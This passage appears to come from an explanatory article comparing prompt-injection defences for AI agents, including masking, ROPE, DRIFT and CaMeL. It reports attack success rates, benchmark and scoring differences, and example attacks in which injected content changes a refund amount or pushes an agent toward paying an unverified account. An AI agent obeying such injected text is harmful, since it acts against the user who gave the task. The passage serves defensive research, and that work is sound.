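All three defences worked best when someone had specified in advance whose text could settle a question. The site owner labelled the reviews, the user named Lily, and the developer ranked the order record above the buyer's evidence. The agent had no such source for checking the electricity bill, so it could only refuse to pay or trust an unverified account number.

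The attack success rates of zero for masking, at most 0.3 percent for ROPE on AgentDyn and 8.9 percent for the specific prompt aren't directly comparable, because the attacks had different aims. The attacks on masking, and most of those on ROPE, tried to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. Zhang and colleagues' attacks changed the outcome of the requested task, which masking isn't guaranteed to prevent. An agent using masking might ask the second model what refund the buyer's evidence supports and receive 1,074.99, which is a valid number. ROPE might miss it too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily check the origin of amounts that the agent works out for itself.

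The studies also used different models. The masking and prompting studies both tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, but ROPE's tests used none of the models from either study. Researchers also score attacks differently. Ma and colleagues corrected the scoring of three attack tasks for every defence they compared, because the original rules could count an attack as successful when it had changed nothing.

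The choice of test greatly affected the results for DRIFT, which two of the studies included. It completed 18 to 32 percent of harmless tasks on AgentDyn, depending on the model, but an average of 88.9 percent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who had adapted it to their own software. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where values come from, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks and 13.3 percent of those in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

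The three newer defences act at different points, so a developer could combine them in a single agent that masks the reviews, checks the recipient of a payment and ranks the remaining sources. None of the three studies tested that combination.
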